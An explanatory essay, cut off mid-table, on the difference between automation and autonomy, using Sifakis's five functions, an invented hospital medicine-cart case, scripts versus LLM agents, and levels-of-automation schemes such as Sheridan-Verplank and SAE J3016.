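# Automation and Autonomy: Choosing Between Human-Assisted and Machine-Empowered Operation

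## What automation and autonomy mean

In automation, a machine carries out a procedure whose responses its designer fixed in advance. Autonomy is a system's capacity to achieve goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in its environment. A lift is automated, while a car is autonomous to the extent that it finds its way through traffic without a driver. The difference matters when deciding how much of a task to hand to a machine, because automation works as long as conditions match what the designer expected. An autonomous system should also cope with unexpected conditions, but it is much harder to build and check. Engineers, standards bodies and philosophers draw the line between the two in different places, and some of them would not call any machine autonomous.

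In *Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2018) compared five machines: a thermostat, a shuttle train that runs automatically, one robot that plays chess, another that plays soccer, and a self-driving car. Each takes readings from sensors, sends commands to actuators (the motors, valves or switches that act on the world) and has a goal. They differ in their surroundings and in how they arrive at a response.

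The thermostat deals with a room and a heater, and its only decisions are to switch the heater on at a minimum temperature and off at a maximum. The shuttle receives numerical data on the position and speed of its cars and the state of its equipment. A program computed beforehand usually keeps it safe, while other commands, computed during the ride, adjust it to the passenger load and to comfort. The chess robot photographs a board. Nobody has worked out its reply to every position beforehand, so it picks a strategy for the current position and looks for a move. The soccer robot does something similar with moving images, under time pressure and among moving players. The self-driving car has the hardest surroundings because vehicles and obstacles enter and leave them unpredictably, traffic rules are hard to state formally, and its goals can conflict with those of other cars.

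A fixed controller, which Sifakis calls an "explicit controller", is a complete table or program, computed before use, that gives the machine's response to every state it can encounter. Sifakis considers the thermostat automated rather than autonomous because it has such a controller, which serves a fixed set of goals in a room the device can fully observe and control, using readings that need no interpretation.

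An autonomous machine must adapt to change as well as operate independently of people. According to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, the predominant definition of autonomy in research on human-robot interaction is the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention. By that definition alone, a thermostat would be one of the most autonomous machines in the house, since it can run all winter without anyone touching it. The requirement to adapt excludes it. Adapting also takes more than reacting to the world. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain that a designer might not prescribe a factory welding robot's exact motor commands, because precise work requires the robot to measure and correct its error as it goes. They still class the robot as automation, because its designers anticipated the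 variations, built in the responses, and engineered the factory around the robot to make it reliable.

### The five functions in a self-driving car

Sifakis breaks autonomy into five functions: perception, reflection, goal management, planning and self-adaptation. To show what they do, Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, take a car that has three other vehicles, a pedestrian and a traffic light around it. (David Harel is a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute.)

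Perception turns images and signals from sensors into something like a list of recognised things: three cars, one pedestrian and one traffic light, with their positions and movements. To sort the images this way, the car must already have the concepts "car", "pedestrian" and "light" in a store of knowledge. Developers usually use neural networks for perception.

Reflection here means building a model of the surroundings and of the car itself, which records where each thing is, how fast it is moving and what it could do next. Stored knowledge can improve these predictions. If the car ahead is of a known type, for example, the store may contain its maximum speed and acceleration. The model must also be updated quickly, because acting on where a pedestrian was a second ago can be dangerous.

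Goal management selects predefined goals that are compatible with one another in the present situation. Some goals are negative (do not collide) and others positive (reach the destination, save fuel, keep the passenger comfortable). Their timescales also differ, from avoiding the pedestrian now to overtaking a lorry to completing the journey. Sifakis gives critical goals, which the car must never violate, priority over goals that it need only pursue as well as it can. Planning then produces a sequence of commands to achieve the selected goals, such as the braking, acceleration and steering that should get the car round the obstacle. Sifakis and Harel compare goal management to strategy and planning to tactics.

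Self-adaptation supervises the other functions. It checks whether the information passing between them is coherent, looks for significant changes in the environment, and alters how the car chooses its goals by revising the estimates that the choice depends on or by adding or removing a goal. If the road ices over, for example, the car needs a new estimate of its braking distance and may need to drop the goal of arriving by nine. In the paper with Harel, this fifth function became "knowledge management". It does mostly the same work, but the paper emphasizes the store of knowledge, to which the function adds new concepts, new goals and new values for the quantities that affect the choice between goals.

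The car repeats all this in a loop. To drive safely, it may have to complete each pass in about a tenth of a second, and a journey can take hundreds of thousands of passes. So any goals the car selects on one pass must also be compatible with those it has already adopted but not yet achieved.

The thermostat needs none of this. It receives the temperature as a number, so it has nothing to perceive in Sifakis's sense. It keeps no model of the room. Its goal never changes, so it doesn't have to choose between goals, and it doesn't have to plan because both of its responses are already in the controller. It also doesn't adapt. If someone leaves a window open in January, it keeps applying the same two thresholds while the heat escapes. Sifakis and Harel put lifts in the same class.

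### Human-assisted and machine-empowered functions

Few machines perform all five functions alone. Sifakis calls a function machine-empowered if the machine performs it without a person, and human-assisted if a person performs it, completes it or corrects the result. The terms apply to individual functions, so one machine can be machine-empowered in planning and human-assisted in perception. A system becomes more autonomous when the machine replaces human intervention in a function, and it is fully autonomous when all five are machine-empowered.

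In a hypothetical hospital, 40 carts carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. For each function, the hospital could choose to rely on the cart or on a member of staff.

| Function | Machine-empowered | Human-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The cart identifies the object in its way as an empty bed | The cart sends a picture to an operator, who identifies the bed |
| Reflection | The cart records on its map that the corridor is blocked | A porter marks the corridor as blocked |
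| Goal management | The cart puts an urgent antibiotic ahead of a routine refill | A pharmacist ranks the deliveries |
| Planning | The cart computes another route | An operator picks the route |
| Self-adaptation | The cart learns that the lifts are slow at visiting time and revises its estimates | An engineer revises the estimates |

Sifakis treats the five functions as independent, so the hospital can mix the two columns as it likes. Even if each function is assigned entirely to a person or entirely to the machine, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible arrangements. Sifakis notes that his model gives only a partial order, not a single ranking, and only among agents that pursue identical goals. The natural reading is that one cart is more autonomous than another if it performs without a person every function that the other does, and at least one more. A cart that recognises obstacles but waits for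 the pharmacist to rank its deliveries is then neither more nor less autonomous than one that ranks its own deliveries but needs an operator to tell it what is in the corridor.

People outside the machine can also supply the autonomy. On many production lines, industrial computers run the process while qualified staff supervise and coordinate it. Sifakis describes the machines in such a factory as automated and says the operators ensure autonomy. The factory adapts to a late delivery or a broken conveyor, even though none of its machines do.

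### Two other ways of drawing the line

*Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Hager, Rus and colleagues, 2015), a white paper for the American computing research community, starts from rules instead of functions. It defines automation as carrying out a process according to a fixed set of rules with little or no human interaction. Automation can be flexible, as when a factory applies different rules to different products, but someone has defined all the rules in advance for the inputs they anticipate. The paper's example is an aircraft's autopilot. It defines an autonomous system as one that can achieve a given goal independently of human input while conforming to rules that constrain its behaviour.

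Both definitions thus include rules, but in automation the rules prescribe what the machine does next, while in autonomy they limit what it may do to reach its goal. An autonomous tractor has to till the field and stay out of the ditches without instructions for every point of every field. Hager and colleagues add that designers cannot define explicit execution rules for every goal and situation. Because an automated system follows prescribed steps, engineers can usually guarantee its output by testing it against all its inputs or a representative set. An autonomous system needs a way to detect when its goal conflicts with its constraints, and to fail gracefully when that happens.

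The roboticist Robin Murphy (2019), in *Automation and Autonomy*, the slides for her textbook on AI robotics, asks four questions about a design.

- **Plans.** Does the machine execute a plan, perhaps one that a designer made once and that it repeats forever, or does it keep generating new ones?
- **Actions.** Can the designer model the system deterministically, or is it too complex for that?
- **Models.** Is the world closed or open? In a closed world everything relevant is known beforehand and the model contains all of it. In an open world the model is only partly correct, and in ways that the designer cannot predict.
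- **Knowledge representation.** Does the machine decide on signals, such as a voltage or a distance, or on symbols, such as the label "door"?

The first answer in each pair belongs to automation and the second to autonomy. Murphy's typical example of automation is an industrial robot, which may need no external sensing because the parts arrive in the right position every time. Her example of autonomy is a robot for exploring Mars. Its designers can only estimate the terrain, and the communication delay is too long for the robot to wait for advice from Earth. She thinks a real design will probably combine elements of both, and the questions are meant to help the designer find out where.

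Murphy also argues for asking these questions early because the answers affect the hardware. Autonomy needs rich sensing, and a robot built for automation or remote control may lack the spare electrical power, carrying capacity, or mounting space for more sensors. In that case, new software will not make it autonomous.

Both of these definitions contrast autonomy with automation. Gammelli and colleagues instead treat autonomy as a subset of automation technologies, the part that involves active decision-making. The difference matters little as long as the reader knows which definition a writer is using, but it explains how one engineer can call a self-driving car automated while another insists that it is more than automated.

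### The chess robot under three definitions

The thermostat and the self-driving car are easy cases, on which all these writers agree. The chess robot is more awkward.

Sifakis wrote in 2018 that an autonomous agent uses at least one of the five functions. The chess robot qualifies because it chooses among goals and plans its moves. He observed that only these two functions are difficult for it, because the board is fully observable, the images of it are unambiguous, and the environment holds no uncertainty. A car-park barrier that reads number plates from a camera would seem to qualify too, because it interprets ambiguous images, but that is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires adaptation. By 2022, Sifakis was less clearly treating the chess robot as autonomous. He and Harel call autonomous systems "very different from game-playing robots", because they have in mind agents that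 replace people in large organisations and must cope with unpredictable environments.

The robot seems autonomous under Hager and colleagues' definition because it has a goal (winning), constraints (the rules of chess), and no execution rule for every position. Chess is finite, so a complete table of best moves exists mathematically, but no one can compute or store it. Hager and colleagues then restate the difference by saying that autonomous systems must be able to act in "dynamic, uncertain, and unanticipated environments". By that standard, the robot is very elaborate automation. A chessboard changes only by legal moves. The opponent's choice is uncertain, but the list of choices is known, and no legal position is unanticipated in the way a mattress on the motorway is.

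Murphy does not discuss this robot, but applying her questions to it produces a tie. Two answers favor autonomy, because the robot generates its plans and reasons with symbols such as "knight" and "check". The other two favor automation, because its moves have exactly the effects that the rules assign to them and its model of the game leaves out nothing relevant. Overall, she would probably classify it as automation, since her general description of autonomy requires adapting to an open world.

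The disagreement is over whether working out a response is enough for autonomy, or whether the machine must do so in a world that its designer could not fully describe. Someone planning to leave the machine unattended has reason to care more about the second requirement. Suppose the players have lost a pawn and replaced it with a bottle top. A human opponent would carry on, but the robot, however well it plans, may not recognize a legal position, and somebody will have to step in. Murphy's third question reveals this weakness, which simply calling the robot "autonomous" would hide.

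### The objection that no machine is autonomous

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", according to *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, and suggests agents that live by their own laws. No car does that, and some engineers have concluded that the word should be dropped.

They include the committee behind *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International, which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, report criticism of its clarity but call it today's prevalent taxonomy, so its choice of words matters. Devitt, Horne and colleagues (2021), in *Trust & Safety*, a chapter of an Australian robotics roadmap, summarise the reasons for avoiding "autonomous". Roboticists long used the word for systems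 with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but as its use spread it came to mean only "automated". It also obscures a vehicle's dependence on others for such things as network connections, data or maintenance. And if autonomy means self-governance, even a level 5 car lacks it, because the car runs on algorithms and goes where its user tells it.

Nicols, an SAE speaker quoted in SAE Update (2022), went further and described "autonomous" as a casual term that the public uses but engineering circles never adopted. This is an exaggeration, since researchers including Murphy, Gammelli and colleagues, and Sifakis use the word in their titles. The worry about the public is more plausible. *Although Autonomous Cars Are Not Yet Manufactured, Their Acceptance Already Is* argues that confusion between "automated" and "autonomous" cars inflates expectations of current technology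 and encourages poor predictions by governments and citizens.

The point about dependence also reveals a gap in Sifakis's definition, which excludes help from people but does not address help from other machines. If the hypothetical hospital's carts get their map from a central server, they may need no human assistance in reflection, but they will still stop when the server stops.

A deeper objection comes from Kant, who distinguished autonomy, in which rational agents give themselves the moral law, from heteronomy, in which something outside them determines what they do. Some researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, use this distinction to argue that autonomy involves a right to be wrong. An agent has that right only if it is accountable for its mistakes, has some insight into the values at stake, and is beyond external control. Machines meet none of these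 conditions, and we would not want them to meet the last. No hospital would keep a medicine cart that nobody could control. The researchers also think that calling technology autonomous blurs the different roles of people and machines and so weakens human authority.

Engineers reply that "autonomous" names a technical capacity. Murphy writes that when roboticists call a robot autonomous, they mean "autonomous capability, not political autonomy", and do not mean that the robot can do the entire job. She traces the robotic sense of "self-governing" to a mechanical tradition. She also accepts the critics' main premise that a robot cannot go beyond what people programmed it to do, though it may replan when something unexpected happens. Devitt and colleagues set out SAE's case against the word but keep it for systems that operate independently or semi-independently under significant uncertainty.

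*Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* distinguishes self-sufficiency, the capability to perform a task without outside help, from self-directedness, the capability to choose one's own goals. Engineers mostly claim that their machines are self-sufficient, and Kantians deny that machines have something closer to self-directedness, so both can be right. The distinction is not always clear-cut, since Sifakis and Harel allow an agent to create new goals as its environment changes. But those goals serve a mission that people gave the agent, so the agent is still far from giving itself the moral law.

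I think the reply succeeds as a defence of the vocabulary, but it requires conceding an important point to the critics. Battaglia, writing on meaningful human control, separates autonomy as a condition of moral agency from autonomy as a description of what a system can do, much as the engineers would. Battaglia then uses this distinction to argue that giving machines authority over human life and death is wrong, however advanced they are. Even if one rejects that conclusion, calling a system "autonomous" in a purely technical sense does not make it accountable. If the invented hospital made all five functions of its carts machine-empowered and a cart delivered the wrong drug, the hospital would still have to find a person or an institution to answer for it.

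## Deciding whether a task needs autonomy or a fixed procedure

A fixed procedure is enough if the designer can write down in advance what the machine should do in every situation it will meet, and it is usually cheaper and easier to check. To find out, the designer can ask, in order, whether they can list every state of the surroundings that matters to the task, whether the machine can observe which of those states it is in, whether its goals stay fixed, and whether they can write a response to each state beforehand. This order helps because nobody can choose a sensor for a state, or write a response to it, if the state is missing from the list.

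The invented hospital's 40 carts can serve as a test case. Each is a waist-high electric cabinet with locked drawers. A pharmacist fills the drawers and selects the destination ward. The cart then drives along corridors it shares with beds, visitors and cleaners, calls a lift by radio if it has to change floors, and waits at the ward for a nurse to unlock the drawer. It has a map, a laser scanner that measures the distance to nearby objects, and a camera.

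### Reasons for answering no

Sifakis uses "autonomic complexity" to mean the particular difficulty of building autonomous systems, and divides it into five types. Each type is a reason to answer no to one of the four questions.

Designers can't list every state in advance when a system's surroundings change in unpredictable ways. Sifakis calls this complexity of adaptation and attributes it to uncertainty from varying loads, moving objects, sudden bursts of events and, most critically, failures and attacks. A lift has a short list of states: which floor it is on, whether the doors are open, and which buttons people have pressed. A cart's designer can list an empty bed, a wet floor and perhaps a child climbing on, but the cart may also meet situations the designer didn't think of.

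Two of the types concern observation. Complexity of perception arises when sensor signals are ambiguous, noisy, or too numerous to sort in time. A white shape in front of the cart may be a sheet over an empty bed or a patient under a sheet. Lack of observability and controllability means the machine has only partial knowledge of its surroundings and partial influence over them. The cart can't see round a corner or make a visitor step aside. More sensors help, but Sifakis warns that they do not remove the uncertainty completely. A camera at the corner would show the cart a bed standing there, but not that a porter is about to push it out.

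Complexity of goal management is the difficulty of choosing, from many goals, a compatible set to which no other goal could be added without conflict. A cart with a single delivery has no such choice to make, but a cart carrying an antibiotic for one ward and refills for two others does when a fourth ward calls for something urgent. Even then, a fixed ranking may be enough, such as urgent items first and the rest in order of loading. The goals change from trip to trip, but the rule for choosing among them doesn't, so a designer can write it down.

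The complexity of planning depends on the surroundings and the type of goal. The simplest goal is never to violate some condition, such as never touching a person. Reaching a condition, such as arriving at the ward, is more complicated, and so is achieving the best result over a period, such as the shortest total delivery time over a shift. The chess robot passes the first three questions but fails this fourth question, because nobody can prepare a reply to every position.

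If the answer is "no", a fixed procedure may still work, because the designer can tell the machine to stop and call an operator in any situation not on the list. Suppose the 40 carts make 1,200 trips a day between them. If one trip in a hundred ends in a call, the staff answer 12 calls a day, which may well be cheaper than a cart that can deal with burst pipes. If one trip in ten does, they answer 120, and the hospital is in effect paying people to drive its carts. This approach works only if the cart can tell that its situation is not on the list and if stopping is safe, as it usually is in a corridor but is not in the fast lane of a motorway.

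### Computing a plan in advance

Whether a designer can write the responses beforehand is partly a mathematical question. Sifakis models the surroundings as a set of states connected by controllable actions, which the machine triggers, and uncontrollable actions, which happen without it. The machine has to reach a state called Target and avoid one called Bad.

In the invented hospital, a cart at Start has a delivery for a ward and can take corridor A or corridor B. Corridor A runs past the emergency department, where the cart either gets through to the ward or blocks the trolley of a trauma team coming out, which is the state Bad. Corridor B ends at a fire door. If the door is open, the cart reaches the ward. If it is shut, the cart is in the state Wait, from which it can go round by the service lift.

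| State | What settles the next step | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The cart's choice | A or B |
| A | Chance | Target or Bad |
| B | Chance | Target or Wait |
| Wait | The cart's choice | Target, by lift |

The computation runs backwards from Target. It builds up a set W of states from which the cart can be certain of reaching Target without passing through Bad:

- W₀ contains only Target.
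- Wₖ₊₁ contains everything in Wₖ, every cart's-choice state with at least one action that leads into Wₖ, and every chance state whose outcomes all lie in Wₖ.

Round one adds Wait to the set, because the lift leads from there to Target. B isn't added yet, because one of its outcomes, Wait, was outside the set when the round began. Round two adds B, because both its outcomes, Target and Wait, are now in the set. Round three adds Start, because the cart can choose B. Round four adds nothing, so the computation stops. A is never added, because one of its outcomes is Bad.

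The designer can now write the fixed controller as a table with two lines: at Start, take corridor B; at Wait, take the lift. If Start had stayed outside the set, no table could have guaranteed the delivery, and the designer would have had to change the goal, the cart or the building.

The rule is based on the worst possible outcome, however unlikely, so it excludes corridor A even if a trauma team comes out only once in ten years. That is reasonable for a goal the cart must never violate, but much too strict for a goal like saving time. For that kind of goal, the designer would do better to consider both how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be.

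The cart in this example pursues a goal, handles chance events and recovers from a shut door, but it is still automation because somebody did the planning once, before the cart moved. Pursuing a goal therefore needs autonomy only when nobody can compute such a table in advance.

Sifakis notes that when the model of the surroundings is finite, algorithms can compute a controller that includes every plan meeting the goals. These algorithms are fast relative to the size of the model. One with n states never needs more than n rounds, because each round before the last adds at least one state. But the model can be very large. If the hospital has 100 stretches of corridor and each may be clear or blocked, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, not counting the positions of the cart. Sifakis writes that for infinite or very complex surroundings, designers cannot produce an explicit controller,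 and theory cannot guarantee that a plan exists. The machine then has to compute plans as it goes, a limited number of steps ahead, using rules of thumb and ready-made outlines of plans.

A route planner that does this is also a program written beforehand, so the boundary is less sharp than the word "table" suggests. The difference is that an engineer can inspect every response in the two-line table before the cart leaves the pharmacy, but can only inspect the route planner's method and try it on a sample of situations.

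### Changing the surroundings instead

The designer can also change the building until the answers become yes. If the hospital gives the trauma teams another way out, corridor A leads only to Target. When the set is recomputed, A and Wait join in round one, B and Start join in round two, and the cart may use either corridor. The hospital could instead give the cart radio control of the fire door, so that the cart would no longer depend on chance to find it open. Sifakis says more generally that deciding at design time what the machine can observe and control can simplify planning significantly.

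For decades, factories have arranged workspaces so that robots can follow a fixed procedure, as with the welding robot that Gammelli and colleagues describe. A fence keeps people out, so the robot's program doesn't have to account for them, and clamps hold each part in place, so the robot doesn't have to locate it. Murphy notes that manufacturers have begun to add sensors to industrial robots instead, so that the robots need fewer fixtures.

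Driverless metros are the best-known case outside the factory. The International Association of Public Transport grades rail automation from 0 to 4, and *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) lists the top two grades as driverless and unattended operation. A metro train can run unattended because no road crosses its track and platform doors open only when a train is standing behind them, so it has little need to detect people on the rails. A tram in a shopping street has to detect people on its track, however good its signalling is.

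Marot and colleagues, who work for the French grid operator RTE, cite these grades but want something different in their own control rooms: an assistant that supports human operators, who would keep control and responsibility. A grid operator can't shut out the weather the way a railway can use platform doors to keep people off the track. Renewable generation and changing demand also keep altering how a power grid behaves, so familiar remedies may fail in new conditions.

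Restricting a machine's surroundings can also remove part of its task. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (Coley, Eyke and Jensen, 2020) compares a toy slot car, which sets its own speed on a fixed track, with a self-driving car in a city. Each succeeds in its own environment. The paper is about machines that search for new molecules. Limiting the search to a fixed list of candidates makes it much easier but excludes every other molecule, and one of those may be the best. Restricting a metro train to its line loses less, because its passengers don't need it to go anywhere else.

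As for money, the cost of altering a site grows with the size of the site, while the cost of a more capable machine grows with the number of machines, on top of a single bill for developing and checking it. Let R be the cost of the alterations, E the extra development and checking, c the extra hardware per machine and n the number of machines. Altering the site is cheaper when

R < E + cn.

Suppose the hospital's figures, which are invented here, are €300,000 for R (doors, marked lanes and lift controls), €200,000 for E and €5,000 for c. For 40 carts the right-hand side is €400,000, so the hospital saves €100,000 by altering the building. For 10 carts it is €250,000, and the more capable carts are cheaper. The two options cost the same at 20 carts. But if a manufacturer spreads the €200,000 over 50 hospitals, each pays only €4,000, the right-hand side for 40 carts drops to €204,000, and the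 more capable carts are cheaper by €96,000.

The same arithmetic helps explain why metro operators alter the line, which has a limited number of stations, while carmakers work on the car because they would otherwise have to alter every road. The arithmetic leaves out upkeep, which can matter a good deal. If a cleaner props open a door that was meant to keep people out, Bad is back in the diagram, but the cart's table hasn't changed.

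### Scripts, workflows and agents

Software designers face the same choice. A script is a fixed sequence of commands. An agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, chooses its own next step. How much the agent may do without approval is a separate setting. A workflow falls between a script and an agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as a predefined order of steps, some of which call a model. The guide recommends starting with a workflow and moving to an agent only when the task requires open-ended exploration or a route that depends on what the program finds along the way.

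*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compares a script and an agent built to download mammography and breast ultrasound reports from a laboratory's web portal at a doctor's practice in Brazil. Both processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. The portal listed other documents with similar names, so the programs had to select the right ones. Over 456 such decisions, the script made 5 mistakes, all unwanted downloads. The agent made 16 mistakes, downloading 11 documents it should have left and missing 5 it should have taken. The script took 16 seconds per patient and cost $0.030 per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost $0.187.

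The test favoured the script because the portal's layout did not change, and coping with layout changes is the main reason to use an agent. The agent also ran on a small, cheap model. The costs cover only computing, not the programmer who repairs the script when the portal changes. The script saves about $0.157 per report, or $11 on a batch of 71. If a repair cost $300 (an invented figure) and the agent needed none, the script would have to fetch about 1,900 reports between portal changes to cover the repair. So for a small practice, accuracy and speed are better reasons to prefer the script than running cost.

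Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, compared hand-built workflows for 19 tasks with an agent that had the same tools and model but planned its own steps. The workflows were generally cheaper and more accurate. On questions about financial reports, the workflow was right 75% of the time and the agent 32%, and the agent cost about eight times as much. The agent was more accurate on four sets of short reasoning puzzles, where it cost two to four times as much. On two of those four, a single call to the model with no tools beat both the agent and the workflow. The workflows also benefited from the authors' labour, since each author spent about six weeks, alongside other work, on one to three tasks.

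Sometimes a model can do that work. In *Compiled AI* (2026), a study led by the company XY.AI Labs, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues had a model write a program once, which then ran without the model. Writing the program took 9,600 tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers charge, while having the model handle requests directly took 552 tokens each. The two approaches therefore use the same number of tokens at about 17 requests (9,600 / 552), and the program uses fewer after that. This count leaves out the work of specifying the task precisely. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) adds that somebody must also install and maintain the environment where a generated script runs, which can be difficult inside a large company.

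The requests in that test were tidy, but Trooskens and colleagues also tried 5,680 invoices from hundreds of suppliers, many of them badly scanned. A pure script got 20.3% of the key fields right, while a model on its own got 80.0%. A fixed workflow that called the model only to read the fields also reached 80.0%, and its median time per invoice was less than half the model's. Its mean time was longer than the model's because about a tenth of the invoices needed retries, some lasting minutes. Trooskens and colleagues conclude that a script suits tasks in which every step has a well-defined answer, a workflow suits tasks with a known order but some steps that need interpretation, and an agent suits tasks whose order of steps has to be discovered during the work.

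Of the four questions, the invoices fail only the one about observation. Each invoice has to be read, but it doesn't need a new plan. *Blueprint First, Model Second*, by Qiu, Ye and colleagues at Alibaba (2025), reports gains from the same division of labour. An expert wrote out the procedure, and a model handled difficult steps but never chose the order of steps. The system passed 35.56% of its tests, against 18.00% for the best earlier system on the same model. It still failed nearly two-thirds of them, so a hard task can remain hard even when the order is fixed.

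Software repair is a harder case for fixed procedures. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a fixed pipeline called Agentless solved 38.8% of a set of programming problems with the model GPT-4o, while an agent called SWE-agent solved 23.2% with the same model. With the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, agents solved between 73% and 78%. The later scores don't include a fixed pipeline, so we can't tell from them which approach is now ahead, but they suggest that agents did poorly at first partly because the models were weaker. There is also reason to expect agents to do well at software repair, since *Kimi-Dev* (2025) observes that fixed pipelines struggle when a repair takes several rounds of small changes, each depending on the result of the one before.

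Better models will probably narrow the accuracy gap between agents and fixed workflows more than the cost gap, because even an agent that never makes a mistake costs money at every step of every run. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), which concerns customs codes, also cites lower variance and easier debugging as advantages of a workflow when a task's stages are stable and known in advance. Both advantages matter to whoever has to explain a wrong result.

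### How each mistake shows in operation

A designer can mistakenly use a script in an open world, where situations arise that nobody listed, or an agent where a script would do. These two mistakes have quite different symptoms.

At best, a script fails visibly when it meets a situation it wasn't written to handle. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that resolves faults in Microsoft's cloud network, partly with agents and partly with fixed procedures. When a firmware update changed the format of a device's output, a fixed procedure could no longer read it and failed, so the system switched to a version that used a language model to interpret the new format.

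A script that carries on after a failure is worse than one that stops. Trooskens and colleagues warn of programs that return wrong values without raising an error, so operators cannot see the failure. Their invoice script finished in under a millisecond and got about one customer name in ten right. Murphy calls the equivalent in robots a functional failure, in which the robot does what its programmers told it to do but not what they intended. If the invented hospital moves a ward's patients upstairs overnight because of a leak, a cart with a fixed table may drive to the old ward, wait at the door and record that it arrived on time. No alarm goes off, because the cart has followed its table correctly. The hospital finds out when a nurse upstairs asks where the medicines are. To catch such errors earlier, somebody has to compare a sample of results with what happened, because the machine's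 own log will show no error.

An agent doing a script's job rarely fails so clearly. Most runs succeed, and the mistake of choosing an agent shows up in the bills, the waiting times and the differences between runs. In the Brazilian study, the agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, with the same patients and instructions. Schulz and colleagues nevertheless give both programs a score of 100% for downloading every expected report, which is hard to reconcile with the five missed reports. A clinic that tracked only that score would not have known that any reports were missing.

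A good test is whether the agent's records show the same steps every time. If they do, the task has a fixed procedure. Malik's system applies this test automatically. By default, it turns an agent's solution into a workflow after at least ten successful runs, provided that at least 90% of the runs followed the same sequence of actions and none broke a safety rule. After fifty more successes and a review by a person, it can remove the language model. In eight months, the share of jobs that ran with no model rose from zero to about 45%, and the agent cost per incident fell by more than 70%. These are the company's own figures, with no control group, and they come from a network in which the same faults recur. Malik acknowledges that the system can fix a procedure after too few cases, replacing an expensive agent with a script that doesn't cover the situations it will meet. The system therefore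 monitors each procedure and brings the model back when one fails.

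## Assigning the parts of a task to a person or a machine

A task that needs autonomy rarely needs it in every part. The invented hospital may want its carts to steer themselves around a bed but want a pharmacist to rank the deliveries. Since 1951, engineers and psychologists have produced several schemes for dividing a task between people and machines. Some help a designer make the division, while others mainly label the result, which is useful to a regulator or a buyer but doesn't specify what to build.

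### Fitts's list

The oldest scheme comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), in which a committee led by the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each did better.

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
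| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The designer assigns each function of a task to a person or a machine, whichever does it better. The hospital would therefore have a computer track 1,200 trips a day, and would call a person when a visitor sits on a cart.

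Some entries on the list are out of date. Fitts's committee limited its comparison to the machines of its day, and sensors now detect far fainter signals than any eye or ear can. A designer can update the list, but relative skill is only part of the decision. A porter may be better than a cart at telling an empty bed from a patient under a sheet, but the hospital can't send a porter with each of its 40 carts. The hospital needs to know whether the cart is good enough, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether a person could respond in time. In *Allocation of Functions Between Man and Machines in Automated Systems*, Nehemiah Jordan (1963) objected to the comparison itself, because people and machines complement each other and a good design uses both in the same task.

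### Ladders of levels

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is about underwater vehicles that an operator controls from a distance. It lists ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision, ranked by how much the computer does without the person. Each is called a level of automation.

| Level | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes the decision and gives it to the computer to carry out |
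| 2 | The computer works out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did |
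| 8 | It does the whole job and reports only if asked |
| 9 | It does the whole job and its program determines whether to report |
| 10 | Its program also determines whether to do the job at all |

The most useful distinction for a designer is between levels 5 and 6, because it determines what the machine does when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose a hospital cart finds a corridor blocked and proposes a detour while the operator is at lunch. At level 5 the cart waits, and at level 6 it takes the detour. The hospital would want level 5 if the detour ran past an operating theatre and level 6 if a late delivery were the bigger danger.

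The scale's levels do not all differ in the same way. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much advice the computer gives, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer tells the person afterwards. The scale also covers a single decision and leaves out the sensing and interpretation that come before it. Developers have since drawn up similar scales for AI agents.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, a cart might photograph and classify an obstacle without help, ask an operator to approve a detour, and then drive the detour on its own. The paper also gives a procedure for choosing these degrees. The designer first proposes a degree of automation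 for each stage and checks how it would affect the operator's workload and awareness. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do, and revises the proposal.

The four stages overlap with Sifakis's five functions. Acquiring and analysing information correspond roughly to perception and reflection, and selecting a decision covers both goal management and planning. Self-adaptation has no counterpart among the four stages, so they do not specify whether a person or the machine revises the cart's estimates when visiting hours change.

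SAE's driving levels are much narrower. The 2021 edition of its J3016 standard separates them by who steers and controls speed, who watches the road and responds to it, who deals with a failure, and whether the system works only in certain conditions.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | If something fails | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
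| 1: driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial | System does both | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional | System | System | User takes over on request | Limited |
| 4: high | System | System | System | Limited |
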